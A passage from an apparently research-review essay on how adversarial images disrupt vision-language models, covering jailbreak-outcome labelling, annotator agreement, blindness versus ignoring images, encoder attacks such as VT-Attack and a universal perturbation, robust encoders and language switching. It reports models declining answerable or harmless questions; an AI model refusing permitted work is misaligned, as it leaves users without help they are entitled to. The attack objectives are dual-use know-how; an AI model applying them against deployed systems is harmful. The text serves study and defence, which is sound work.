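Erol also tried a simple rule-based labeller, which put every failed caption under object blindness. This was almost inevitable, because a caption counted as failed only if it shared no content word with the reference caption, and the labeller assigned object blindness whenever it found no words in common. The same rule mislabelled answers to a question about whether some boats were seaworthy. The reference answer was "yes", and both models discussed the boats without using that word, so the labeller assigned object blindness to both answers.

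*Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) classifies replies to jailbreak attempts in two stages. Many earlier studies had counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, even if the reply was irrelevant. The first stage therefore adds a third outcome to success and refusal, called "non-following", for replies that misread the request, merely repeat it or have nothing to do with it. The second stage grades how harmful the successful attacks are and how firm the refusals are.

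Nearly everything that Hoscilowicz and Janicki count as success would be non-following in this scheme. The scheme can therefore separate confusion from a jailbreak, but not one kind of confusion from another. It does include an explicit order of precedence, in which non-following outranks every kind of refusal. Most of the replies from Llama 3.2 Vision were classed as non-following, often because the model had answered a harmless request with a generic refusal. Many of these replies would have counted as refusals if refusal had come first.

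### How far to trust the labels

Raw agreement between two labellers can be misleading, because they will agree on some items by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of items on which the two labellers agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three judge models labelled 25 of 50 replies as refusals, and the majority of three people labelled 20. The two agreed on 45 replies, so $P_o$ is 0.9. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, which gives a kappa of 0.8. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two labellers.

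How well annotators agree depends on the question they are asked. In *HALP* (2026), three annotators labelled hallucinations in VLM answers and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. Von Recum and colleagues had four annotators choose among more than a dozen reasons for refusing, and their kappas with the majority label ranged from 0.50 to 0.61. All four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases, though the researchers had deliberately picked unusual examples.

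Annotators agreed least when they had to name a cause. Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *HalluPrism*, asked three people to decide whether 200 VLM answers showed weak visual evidence, reliance on language habits, a faulty link between text and image, a mixture of these, something unclear or no failure. Fleiss' kappa was 0.236, rising to 0.48 when the only question was whether an answer had any of these sources of error. Automated probes also had trouble telling the three causes apart. When Prakash and colleagues damaged the input in a way meant to affect one probe, that probe responded most in only 18 of 48 checks.

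These studies used different tasks, so the kappas aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest it is easier to label what an output contains than why the model produced it. This is an advantage for the five types, which all describe the output.

Judge models also do best on narrow questions. In *HALP*, GPT-4 matched the human consensus on hallucinations in 97% of 200 cases. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) assigned exactly one code to each error, and the human label, GPT-5.2 and Claude all agreed on 68.2% of errors. Judging pictures seems harder. When a judge model and people in *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) decided whether generated images, videos and other outputs were correct, they agreed 70.8% of the time overall and 66.5% on images. Agreement between judge models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), which labels hallucinations in satellite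 and aerial images, compares its judges only with one another, so a mistake they all make would go unnoticed.

Blindness is likely to be particularly hard to label automatically, because refusal detectors tend to treat "I can't" as a refusal whatever the reason. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) searched replies for set phrases, including statements of inability. The search matched human labels 80% of the time (kappa 0.60) and found more refusals than people did. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the widely used classifier WildGuard labelled some replies as refusals when the model had stated a limitation and then offered partial help. Human annotators were divided on these. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), people found a substantive answer in 27.2% of 500 replies that a judge model had labelled as refusals.

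The collapse label is largely untested. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* left degenerate and empty outputs out of its human check, so its kappa of 0.8 does not cover them. Results may also be worse on attacked models in general, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges of harmful text fell to near chance on outputs produced under attack.

It is probably safer to give a judge model the six tests as separate yes-or-no questions than to ask it to pick one of five labels. The first four tests require only the text. The last two also depend on what is in the picture, and if the judge is itself a VLM, the adversarial image may disrupt it too. At a budget of 0.01, showing the judge the clean original avoids this problem, since a person would see no difference between the two images. At an unlimited budget, the answers have to be judged against the adversarial image itself, so a person should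 write down what it shows before any model judges them.

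## Blindness and ignoring the image

In cases of blindness, the model writes that it can't see the image, which warns the user that the reply contains no information from it. A model can also ignore the image without saying so. If someone asks what colour a bus is, it may reply "red" because many buses are red.

Safety refusals and correct reports of noise can look similar, so it helps to set all four side by side.

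| Behaviour | Example of a reply | Can the user tell from the text? | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated blindness | "I can't see any image" | Yes | The model also fails easy questions about the picture |
| Ignoring the image | "The bus is red" | No | A blank image produces the same answers |
| Safety refusal | "I can't assist with this" | Usually | The model answers when its instructions change |
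| Correct report of noise | "This is static" | Only by looking at the picture | A person sees static too |

A model that says it can't see an image may still be receiving some information from it. A tester can check by asking a multiple-choice question, such as whether the picture shows a bus, a dog or a page of text. If the model answers correctly more often than it does with a blank image, some visual information got through. Hoscilowicz and Janicki don't report such a check, so it is unknown how many of their apparently blind models received no visual information.

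### The no-image control

Testers can tell that a model is ignoring the image only by comparing its answers. They ask the same question with the image, with a blank image and with no image.

In an invented example, a hundred photos each show one bus. There are 40 red buses, 30 yellow and 30 green. The question is always "What colour is the bus?"

| Input | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photo | Various colours | 96 |
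| Adversarial version of the photo | "Red" 100 times | 40 |
| Blank grey image | "Red" 100 times | 40 |
| No image | "Red" 70 times, "there is no image" 30 times | 28 |

The results suggest that the model is ignoring the adversarial photos. It still gets 40 buses right, but the blank image shows that it would get the same score by always answering "red". From the first two rows alone, a tester might conclude that the attack only partly blinded the model.

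If the model had answered correctly for 60 of the adversarial photos, some information about the buses must have survived. If it had answered "purple" a hundred times, the answers would be just as useless, but the model would not be ignoring the image. Something in the altered pixels would be causing those answers, since a blank image doesn't have that effect.

A blank image is a closer baseline for an adversarial image than no image, because both fill the same positions in the sequence with visual tokens, though the blank image's tokens carry almost no content. Without an image, the sequence has no visual tokens, and the model may respond that the image is missing, as it does 30 times in the example. The blank-image baseline works best with a specific question, because a model asked to describe a blank image can correctly answer that it is grey. Greedy decoding also helps, as it did in the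 tests of He and colleagues.

### What the control cannot prove

The control works reasonably well on a hundred buses. It is much weaker as a verdict on a single answer, and Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, ran into exactly this problem. They wanted to know whether a model's internal activity reveals that it is answering without really using an image it was given. For that they needed examples with labels, and they state that nobody can tell from the output alone whether a given answer used the image. So they ran each question with and without its image and labelled the pair by a rule:

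- The answer counts as mirage-like if both runs reach the same answer in similar words.
- It counts as non-mirage-like if the run without the image says that it lacks visual information or can't answer.
- It is ambiguous if the run without the image answers confidently but the two replies differ in answer or content.

"Similar words" means a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the word counts of the two replies. Take "No, the lungs are clear" and "No, the lungs look clear". They share four of their five words, which gives a similarity of 0.8. But "No, the lungs are clear" and "No, I see no pneumonia" have a similarity of only 0.34, so the same verdict in other words lands in the ambiguous group. (These replies are only for illustration. Ben-Levi and colleagues left out replies shorter than ten tokens.)

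Each label can be wrong. Matching answers don't prove that the model ignored the image, because the image may support the answer it would have guessed anyway. For example, a model that correctly identifies a red bus gives the same answer as one that always answers "red". A model may also change its answer without using the image's content, because adding visual tokens changes the input, which may be enough to change its guess. Ben-Levi and colleagues set aside cases where the answers differ for this reason. A model that responds that it can't answer without an image may still ignore an image when given one. This last problem matters most for adversarial images, which supply all the visual tokens but with useless content. A blank-image run would have helped here, but the study doesn't include one.

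Ben-Levi and colleagues used these labels to train small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-weight Qwen3-VL. They reworded each question four times and looked for cases where the rewording alone flipped the label, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, linear probes were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where guessing gets 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the replies was right 62% and 59% of the time. The models' internal activity does seem to track the label, though not reliably enough to judge a single answer.

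Probes that used the difference between the two runs did far better, at 97% and 96%. These figures deserve some suspicion because both the labelling rule and the probes use the run without the image, so the probes may partly be recovering the rule. They also require running the model twice, which is no easier than the control.

The image encoder and the projection contained no detectable trace of the label. If that is right, a model can encode an ordinary image well and still ignore it, because the language model does not use the information.

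Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that ignoring the image has two versions. In one, the question gives the answer away. In the other, the question evokes a typical picture, and the model answers as if it had that picture in front of it. To measure how much the question alone helps, they compare the probability of the correct answer $a^*$ given the question $Q$ with its probability given only a null prompt $Q_\emptyset$, "What is the answer?":

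$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

For Ovis, reading the question raised the log-likelihood of the correct answer by an average of 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level multiple-choice questions. If the logarithm is natural, reading a typical question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the average was −0.41, so reading the question made the correct answer less likely. But mirage-like answers were also common on VQA-RAD, and 98% of them were to questions that a judge model considered impossible to answer without the scan. The text can't have supplied those answers, which is at least consistent with the model imagining a picture. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the distinction between relying on the text and imagining a picture a hypothesis, because all their evidence is correlational.

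Either version can produce a right answer for the wrong reason. That is arguably worse for users than a reply that the model can't see the image, because a run of correct answers leads them to trust the model more than they should.

### How an attack destroys visual information

An attacker can also keep useful visual information from reaching the language model. The obvious target is the image encoder, because everything the model receives about the image passes through it.

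VT-Attack, the 2024 method in *Break the Visual Perception*, disrupts the image encoder's output using 1,000 PGD iterations per image, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. It optimizes the sum of three objectives. The first pushes each visual token as far as possible from its original value. The second groups the original tokens into clusters, which tend to correspond to objects or regions, and pushes each token away from the centre of its original cluster, so that neighbouring patches of the same dog, for example, no longer resemble each other. The third makes the encoder's summary of the whole image less similar to a correct caption.

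Damage was measured by the CLIP score, which measures how well a caption fits the original image. For seven models with CLIP-type encoders, captions of clean images scored between 30 and 33, and captions of attacked images scored between 16 and 21. Random noise of similar size barely changed the score. For LLaVA, the clustering objective alone lowered the score to 20.58 and all three objectives together lowered it to 20.33, so the other two added little.

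The model Otter answered different kinds of questions about the same attacked images, and people judged its answers. The table gives the share they judged wrong.

| Attack | Short captions | Specific questions | Detailed descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight random noise | 8.9% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Attack on the whole model's output | 81.2% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| VT-Attack on the encoder | 91.4% | 71.5% | 82.8% |

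The attack on the whole model ruined most captions, but the model could still answer questions such as "Can you see any shoes in this image?" almost as well as before. It had not gone blind. The attack had found a way to spoil one kind of reply and left most of the visual information where it was. So a false caption is poor evidence that a model can't see, and a tester needs to ask several different questions before concluding that it can't. VT-Attack does damage of the more general kind. (With only ten questions of each type, the exact percentages are not worth much.)

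In the printed examples, once the attack had ruined the visual tokens, LLaVA wrote captions that were either fluent but false or loops such as "the question, the question". It described a dog as "a person holding a cellphone" and some monkeys in a tree as "a person holding a cup". It never reported that it saw nothing. Several models given the same attacked image described quite different things, which suggests that the attack removed the image's content rather than replacing it with another object. Captions of attacked images also had higher perplexity than captions of clean images.

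LLaVA was probably not ignoring the image when it invented people with cups. The appendix reports that, with an attacked image in the prompt, LLaVA also failed to answer "What is artificial intelligence?", which it could have answered easily if it were ignoring the image. The ruined tokens were still acting on the language model, and they disrupted even replies that needed no visual information. *Break the Visual Perception* suggests that LLaVA is especially sensitive because its projection is so simple.

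### One perturbation for every image

VT-Attack computes a new perturbation for each picture. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces VEV-UAP, a single perturbation that works on nearly any picture.

Kim and colleagues first looked for the weakest part of the encoder. In each layer, every patch produces three vectors. The query and key vectors determine how much one patch draws on another, and the value vector is the content a patch passes on. They attacked each type of vector separately in early, middle and late layers, and measured how far the language model's final internal state moved. In LLaVA-1.5, the middle-layer value vectors were the weakest part. Attacking them changed 93.6% of the model's answers to a question about the main object in a picture. Attacking the value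 vectors in all layers at once changed only 21.8%, because the effort was spread too thinly.

The claim that value vectors are the general weak spot of such encoders is less convincing. For InstructBLIP, attacking the middle-layer queries or keys worked about as well as attacking the values (92.3% and 91.5%, against 93.7%). For Qwen2.5-VL, almost every choice of target did a lot of damage.

The final attack looks for one perturbation $\delta$ that changes the middle-layer value vectors $V_l$ as much as possible, on average over a large set of images $\mathcal{X}$ and the chosen layers $L$:

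$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|\,|L|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \sum_{l \in L} \big(1 - \cos(V_l(x), V_l(x+\delta))\big)$$

Kim and colleagues used 200,000 photographs and limited the perturbation to 16/255, twice the limit in VT-Attack. Computing the perturbation took about three hours for LLaVA-1.5, and it can then be added to other images without being recomputed. The attack does not use or alter the language model or the text of the prompt.

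The next table shows percentage accuracy on two question sets. VQAv2 has open-ended questions about photographs, and ScienceQA has multiple-choice questions from science lessons.

| Model | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked | ScienceQA, clean | ScienceQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 80.0 | 0.3 | 73.4 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA | 56.6 | 2.1 | 59.5 | 1.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 75.6 | 46.8 | 54.3 | 44.6 |
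| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.8 | 42.8 | 76.0 | 66.3 |

Blindness alone can't explain the two LLaVA models' low scores. A model that guessed without seeing the image would still get some multiple-choice questions right, but LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.7%. Kim and colleagues write that the LLaVA models often produced repetitive or meaningless phrases, which explains the scores better. This is collapse, which probably began with the loss of visual information.

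Qwen2.5-VL and InstructBLIP seem more to be guessing from the question. They kept most of their score on ScienceQA, where the text often helps, and lost far more on VQAv2. But the tables contain no results for a blank or missing image, so it is unclear whether Qwen would score the same 42.8% without an image or was still getting some information from it.

Changes inside the encoders show how an attack could make answers independent of the picture. After the attack, the value vectors of different photographs became very similar, with the same stripes of high and low numbers in each. If photographs of a bus and a dog produce nearly the same vectors, the language model can't tell them apart, so its answer depends on the question and the perturbation, and hardly at all on the photograph.

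The attack uses only the encoder, so it also affects every model built on that encoder. LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 received the same perturbation in the tests above. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 share another encoder but have different language models. One perturbation changed 97.0% of InstructBLIP's captions and 92.5% of MiniGPT-4's beyond a fairly strict similarity threshold. Without an attack, two captions of the same image differed that much in 2.1% and 13.8% of cases, respectively. These results show transfer between language models, not between encoders, so the attack is much less useful to someone who doesn't know the target's encoder.

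Both attacks wreck the visual tokens, and the studies report false captions, wrong answers and loops. Neither study supports the idea that a model will usually say when it can't see the image. Something more than missing information must be needed to produce that response. Hoscilowicz and Janicki, who saw it mostly with patches, don't identify what that is.

### Inability or refusal?

Some attacked models reply "I can't assist with that". They may be unable to see the picture, or they may have learned to decline in such situations.

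In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) show that a model can claim inability even when it sees well enough. They asked three open models 2,000 questions from each of three collections, first with an ordinary instruction and then with a cautious one, keeping the images the same. The cautious instruction told the model to abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible, and gave it a sentence to use when abstaining.

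| Model | VQAv2, ordinary → cautious | GQA, ordinary → cautious | POPE, ordinary → cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0% → 32% | 0% → 28% | 0% → 56% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0% → 13% | 0% → 3% | 0% → 4% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7% → 44% | 4% → 40% | 6% → 36% |

The figures are the share of questions that a model declined to answer. (The paper labels them as percentages but prints fractions, such as 0.32. A later table in the same paper confirms the reading above.)

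The 56% is probably too high, because it counts any reply containing the words "not visible" as a refusal. POPE questions are about whether a certain object is in the picture, so "not visible" can easily mean "no". In one printed example, the question is whether there is a car in the image, and Qwen3-VL answers "No" under the ordinary instruction and "Not visible" under the cautious one.

Gupta and Chakraborty then tested whether the refusing models were still using the image. They took the first word of each reply and compared its score for the original image with its score for a heavily blurred copy. The blur was only for comparison and did not cause the refusals. The score still depended on the image when the model refused, so the image was still influencing the reply. But the first word of a refusal is something like "Not", and its sensitivity to the image doesn't show that the model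 had the right answer ready. The paper's main text also describes visual influence as preserved throughout, but the captions of two appendix figures describe it as weaker in the deeper layers when Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.6 refuse.

The entropy of the output distribution was broadly similar for questions the models answered and questions they declined, as was the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens. Refusals of this kind therefore do not simply reflect uncertainty about the next word.

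The better evidence comes from changing the models' internal state. Gupta and Chakraborty measured the average difference in the network's activity between refusing and answering, then subtracted it. On VQAv2, Qwen3-VL's refusals fell from 32% to 9%. Correct answers rose by 18 percentage points and wrong ones by only 5, so in most cases the model apparently could have answered. On GQA, however, correct answers rose by 10 points and wrong ones by 13. On POPE, correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, which is about what guessing would produce, since every answer is yes or no. The paper describes the increase in false answers as modest, which seems inconsistent with the rise from 3% to 33% on POPE. Either many of the refusals were justified or the intervention damaged the answers.

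The study used only intact images, so it can't show what "I can't assist" means in response to an adversarial one, but it does show that the words can't be taken at face value. Grok 4's reply about a "jailbreak image" is more likely a learned refusal, and arguably a justified one, since someone had optimised the picture to disturb models. A bare "I can't assist with that" may or may not be a refusal.

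Suppressing a model's tendency to refuse could show whether it is blind to an adversarial image or ignoring it. If the model then describes the picture correctly, it could see it all along. If it produces nonsense or a stock answer, it could not see the picture, and the refusal had hidden this. The test only works at small perturbation budgets, where the original content is still there to describe. Outside testers can't change a commercial model's internal state, but they can reword the request and ask easy questions about the picture.

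### Image encoders that resist attacks

Simple image processing helps only sometimes. Against VEV-UAP, saving images as high-quality JPEGs cut the share of changed captions from 95.3% to 49.1% for LLaVA-1.5, but only from 98.7% to 94.2% for Qwen2.5-VL. Against VT-Attack, adding random noise as strong as the perturbation restored about a quarter of the CLIP score that BLIP-2 had lost.

A more thorough remedy is to retrain the encoder through adversarial training. Each training step searches for the small change to the image that does the most harm, then adjusts the weights to reduce that harm. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form, and Schlarmann and colleagues applied it to CLIP's image encoder in *Robust CLIP* (2024). This suits VLMs because many of them use a CLIP encoder. The retrained encoder can replace the original if it still produces vectors like those the language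 model was trained on.

Training a model to resist attacks usually lowers its accuracy on clean images and on subjects outside the training data. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this loss to the training target in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*. Many methods pull the vector of an attacked image towards the text vector of its correct label but do little to control how close it is to the other labels. An image of a wolf should end up near "wolf" and closer to "dog" than to "teapot", but such training can disturb that order.

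They also found that CLIP was often more certain about an attacked image than about a clean one, which may help explain why models rarely report blindness. If a VLM's encoder behaves the same way, the language model receives no sign that anything is wrong. This is a guess, because CLIP's certainty concerns the choice between labels, and a VLM uses the encoder's patch vectors without labels.

Their method, UCAT, trains the encoder to preserve the whole pattern of scores and also their overall size. Softmax throws the size away. Scores of 5 and 3 for two labels give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 3 and 1. Lu and colleagues treat the exponential of each rescaled score as an amount of evidence. With $C$ labels and a total of $\alpha_0$, the uncertainty due to lack of evidence is

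$$\mathrm{EU}(x) = \frac{C}{\alpha_0 + C}$$

Without the rescaling, the first pair of scores totals about 168 and has an uncertainty of 0.01. The second pair totals about 23 and has an uncertainty of 0.08, about seven times as high, although the probabilities are identical. An encoder with this measure can in principle distinguish an image that probably shows a wolf from one where almost nothing is recognizable but a wolf is the best guess.

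Lu and colleagues tested UCAT on 16 classification datasets and on MS-COCO, whose images have several labels each. They report that it calibrates uncertainty much better and maintains accuracy on clean images, but they describe its robustness more modestly, as "competitive" with other methods. They illustrate CLIP's false certainty with a perturbation budget of 1/255, while VT-Attack uses 8/255 and VEV-UAP uses 16/255. An encoder that withstands the smaller perturbation may still fail under the larger ones.

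Classification is also an easier test than description. An encoder can keep enough information to choose "bus" from a list and still lose the bus's colour, the number on its front and the people waiting at the stop. The no-image control can test whether a retrained encoder prevents blindness in a VLM. If it does, the model should answer clearly better on attacked photos than it does with a blank image, and nearly as well on clean photos as it did with its old encoder.

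## Language switching

In language switching, a model answers wholly or partly in a language or script that the user did not ask for. Hoscilowicz and Janicki report only switches from an English prompt to a non-English script, and they print no example. The outputs in their tables are all in English, and their screenshot captions mention invented scenes and noise but no foreign text. So it is unknown which languages the attacked models switched to, or whether whole answers changed language or only a few characters did.

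Nearly all the detailed evidence on language switching comes from models that were not under attack. Some are VLMs, which can answer in the wrong language more often when a question comes with an image, and the rest are text-only models.

### Code-switching, English by default and stray characters

People who speak several languages often mix them, which linguists call code-switching, and a good answer sometimes has to mix languages too. A Korean answer about programming may need the word "Python", and an English explanation of a Chinese proverb should quote the proverb. Zhang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) that restricting a model to one language would spoil such answers. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues call mistaken switches "language confusion" in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024).

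Some models tend to answer in English whatever the language of the question, so an English reply to a Hindi question about an adversarial image may have nothing to do with the attack. A tester can check by asking the same question about the clean image. English prompts avoid this ambiguity because English is the expected language of the reply.

An English caption with one stray Chinese word is still usable by many readers who couldn't read a caption entirely in Chinese. Stray characters also appear without an attack. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues gave five leading models a translation test, between 0% and 2.3% of each model's answers contained stray Chinese or Japanese characters. It makes sense to count these milder cases separately from answers that are mostly in the wrong language.

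Marchisio and colleagues do this with two pass rates. Let $R$ be the set of all answers, $E_L$ the answers with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ the answers with at least one stray word. Then

$$\mathrm{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}$$

Suppose 20 of 100 answers have a line in the wrong language, and 4 of the other 80 have a stray word from another language. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is 80%, and the word-level pass rate (WPR) is 76/80, or 95%. Neither rate is very useful alone. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic questions in English and one properly in Arabic, its WPR is 100%, because the calculation excludes the 99 English answers.

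An automatic language identifier checks each line of more than four words. The test for stray words looks for English words in answers written in a non-Latin script, and for non-Latin characters in answers written in a Latin script. In an English answer, this test would catch a Chinese character but miss a French word.

Switching away from English seems to be rare in normal use. The 12 text models that Marchisio and colleagues tested had line-level pass rates between 98.5% and 100% on English questions, even though some did poorly in other languages. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 100% in English but averaged 46% over all 15 languages. If adversarial images often make a model abandon English, they are changing its usual behaviour.

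### Adding an image makes English answers more likely

*Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?* (Hinck, Holtermann et al., 2024) compared two versions of 7,740 questions in 14 languages. One version included an image, and the other replaced the image with a text description of it. A language identifier classified the language of the answers, and the researchers used 1,000 hand-labelled answers to correct for its errors.

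All four models tested answered in the language of the question less often when they got the image instead of a text description. Depending on the set of questions, the rate fell by 5.9 to 13.7 percentage points for the 7-billion-weight LLaVA-1.5, 10.8 to 19.2 points for the 13-billion-weight version, and 42.9 to 52.9 points for the small LLaVA-Gemma. The fourth model, BakLLaVA, showed no statistically significant fall on one of the three sets. Part of the effect may come from losing the description, which, if it was in the language of the question, gave the model more text in that language to follow.

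LLaVA's switch to English had three obvious possible causes. Its language model, Vicuna, was trained mostly on English text. Its image encoder, CLIP, was trained on English captions. And more than 99% of the examples used to train the combined model to discuss images were in English. Hinck and colleagues trained 14 versions of LLaVA to separate these causes, and measured how each change affected answers to questions in Chinese and German.

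| Change | Effect on Chinese | Effect on German |
|---|---|---|
| A bilingual language model in place of Vicuna | 17 points better | 7 points better |
| DINOv2, an encoder trained without language, in place of CLIP | 20 points worse | 11 points worse |
| Training examples machine-translated into the target language | 16 points worse | 37 points worse |

Only changing the language model had the expected effect. Training on German examples unexpectedly made a model less likely to answer in German, which Hinck and colleagues suggest may be due to poor machine translation. They also suspect that DINOv2 may not work well with these language models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the language model matters, but it doesn't rule out effects from the encoder or the training data.

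In a two-dimensional map of the language model's inputs, the visual tokens formed a separate cluster from the text of any language. This counts against the idea that the projection turns images into something like English words, although such maps are only suggestive.

A stronger test changed the language model's internal state while it was writing. Hinck and colleagues took the sentence "Describe this image in detail." and its translation into the target language, ran both through the model, and subtracted the resulting states at layer $l$, about a third of the way through the network:

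$$a_{lang} = h_l(x_{lang}) - h_l(x_{en})$$

They added this difference to the output of the same layer for every token the model generated. This reduced the fall caused by the image from 8.5 points to 3.0 for the smaller LLaVA-1.5, from 17.5 to 10.3 for the larger one, and from 68.1 to 51.3 for LLaVA-Gemma. BakLLaVA went from a fall of 7.3 points to a gain of 9.8. The 68.1-point fall is larger than any in the first experiment, so the figures from the two experiments are apparently not comparable.

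Hinck and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the language model. Their result does show that a simple change in the language model's intermediate layers can alter the language of the answer. But with the vector added, BakLLaVA did better with an image than it had originally done without one. This suggests that the vector pushes answers towards the target language in general rather than specifically undoing the image's effect, so it could help even if the fault began elsewhere.

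Newer models show the preference for English too. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) gave VLMs a correct caption in another language and a wrong one in English, and most models preferred the wrong English caption. Gemma 3 had the strongest bias and Qwen 3 the weakest. The test measures how models judge captions, so a model could fail it and still write in the right language.

In all of these cases the shift is towards English, whereas Hoscilowicz and Janicki saw models switch away from it. Their attack is still consistent with the more basic finding that an image can affect which language a model answers in, even though a photo of a bus, for example, contains no information about which language the user wants.

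### How text models slip into another language

A text model can only write a word in the wrong language if that word has a reasonable probability. Marchisio and colleagues therefore looked at the next-token distribution at each confusion point, the position where the first token of the wrong language appears. They asked Cohere's model Command R 15 questions in Chinese and found English in five of the answers, with nine confusion points.

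The average entropy was 1.228 at those nine points and 0.356 elsewhere. Top-p sampling also had more tokens to choose from, with an average of 3.56 compared with 1.61 elsewhere. In one example, the model drew the English word "called", which was only the third most likely token but had a 22% chance of selection. The higher uncertainty was confined to a few positions, so the average entropy over whole answers hardly differed, at 0.353 for answers that contained a switch and 0.365 for those that didn't.

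Nine data points from one model is very little evidence, and a correlation doesn't show that flat distributions cause switching. The temperature tests on the same model are more convincing, because raising the temperature flattens the distribution without changing anything else. The average word-level pass rate fell from 97.2% with greedy decoding to 86.5% at a temperature of 1 (according to the results table; the paper's text gives 83.5%). In Japanese it fell from 96.9% to 74.5%.

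Unlucky sampling explains only part of language switching. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the wrong-language token was the most probable one at 56.74% of confusion points, so greedy decoding would have chosen it too. A token in the right language was among the top three in 99.29% of cases. These rankings are compatible with a fairly flat distribution, since a token can rank first with a probability of only 30%.

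They also found a bias in the last step of the calculation. The score of token $i$ is the product of the hidden state $h$ and the token's own output vector $e_i$:

$$z_i = \|h\| \cdot \|e_i\| \cdot \cos(h, e_i)$$

If two tokens fit the context equally well, with the same positive cosine, the one with the longer vector gets the higher score. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors in the longest 5%, compared with 4.6% of Latin-script tokens and 0.1% of tokens from less common languages. This could explain why Chinese characters appear in a Hebrew sentence. Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explain switches between English and Chinese, because both languages have many tokens with long vectors.

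Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, traced where in the network the switch happens, using a tool that converts the hidden state at each layer into a provisional list of next tokens. In Llama 3 8B, English tokens dominated the list in the early and middle layers even when the question was in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish or Chinese. Tokens of the correct language overtook English in the last few layers when the model answered in that language, but English remained dominant when it didn't.

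They next measured how much each neuron in the network's feed-forward layers raised the log-probability of the wrong token. The influential neurons were mostly in the final layers. Of these neurons, the researchers picked the 100 whose influence had dropped most in a version of Llama 3 with multilingual training, and set their activity to zero. The share of lines in the right language rose from 35.7% to 77.8%, averaged over 14 languages. Doing the same to the 100 neurons that most often appeared among the influential ones left the share almost unchanged, at 35.8%.

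The edit had small side effects, lowering accuracy by 1.5 points on a multilingual reasoning test and 0.2 points on a sentiment test. But the paper's claim that the edit matches multilingual training for most languages is too generous. The multilingual version got 98.0% of lines right, while the edited model got only 40% right in Korean and 50% in Japanese.

This mechanism also leads to English, because Llama 3 begins with something close to English and sometimes fails to convert it into the target language. An English answer needs no conversion, so the same failure can't turn it into Chinese.

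### Models that leave English

A few foreign words in a mostly English prompt can make a model answer in another language. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OLA* with questions such as "What is the reason for doing a warm-up set before the main exercise?", where the words for "warm-up set" and "exercise" were in Korean. Bilingual annotators agreed that the answer should be in English, but Gemini 3 Pro answered in English only 21.7% of the time and GPT-5.1 24.4%. With Chinese words instead of Korean, GPT-5.1 answered in English 8.8% of the time.

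All the models could answer in the right language, since their pass rates were nearly perfect when the prompt stated which one to use. Without that instruction, they seemed to follow superficial cues. An answer was more likely to be in Korean if more of the prompt was in Korean script or its last word was Korean. So a model's choice of English can be quite fragile, though an adversarial image with no foreign text wouldn't supply these cues.

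Difficult problems can also make a model switch languages. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave eight models mathematics problems in eight languages at four levels of difficulty, and told them to think and answer in the language of the problem. OLMo-3-7B-Think gave 77.6% of its answers to Chinese problems in Chinese at the easiest level, but only 13.9% at the next.

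Switching languages may sometimes help. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did 97.9% of its thinking in Bengali on the easiest Bengali problems but only 1.6% at the next difficulty level. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 47.5% to 50.9%, although the problems were harder. Shafique and Marchisio think such models fall back on the language they reason in best. The three models without a separate thinking stage had no comparable collapse in the language of their answers, and neither did Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, so the effect isn't universal even among reasoning models. For research on adversarial images, this means that a change of language doesn't prove that something has damaged the input.

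### From a flat distribution to another language

These findings suggest an explanation for language switching under an entropy attack:

1. The adversarial image flattens the next-token distribution.
2. Tokens from several languages end up with similar probabilities.
3. The model picks a token in the wrong language.
4. The rest of the answer continues in that language.

Hoscilowicz and Janicki's measurements support the first step, though only for the opening token and mainly with white-box access.

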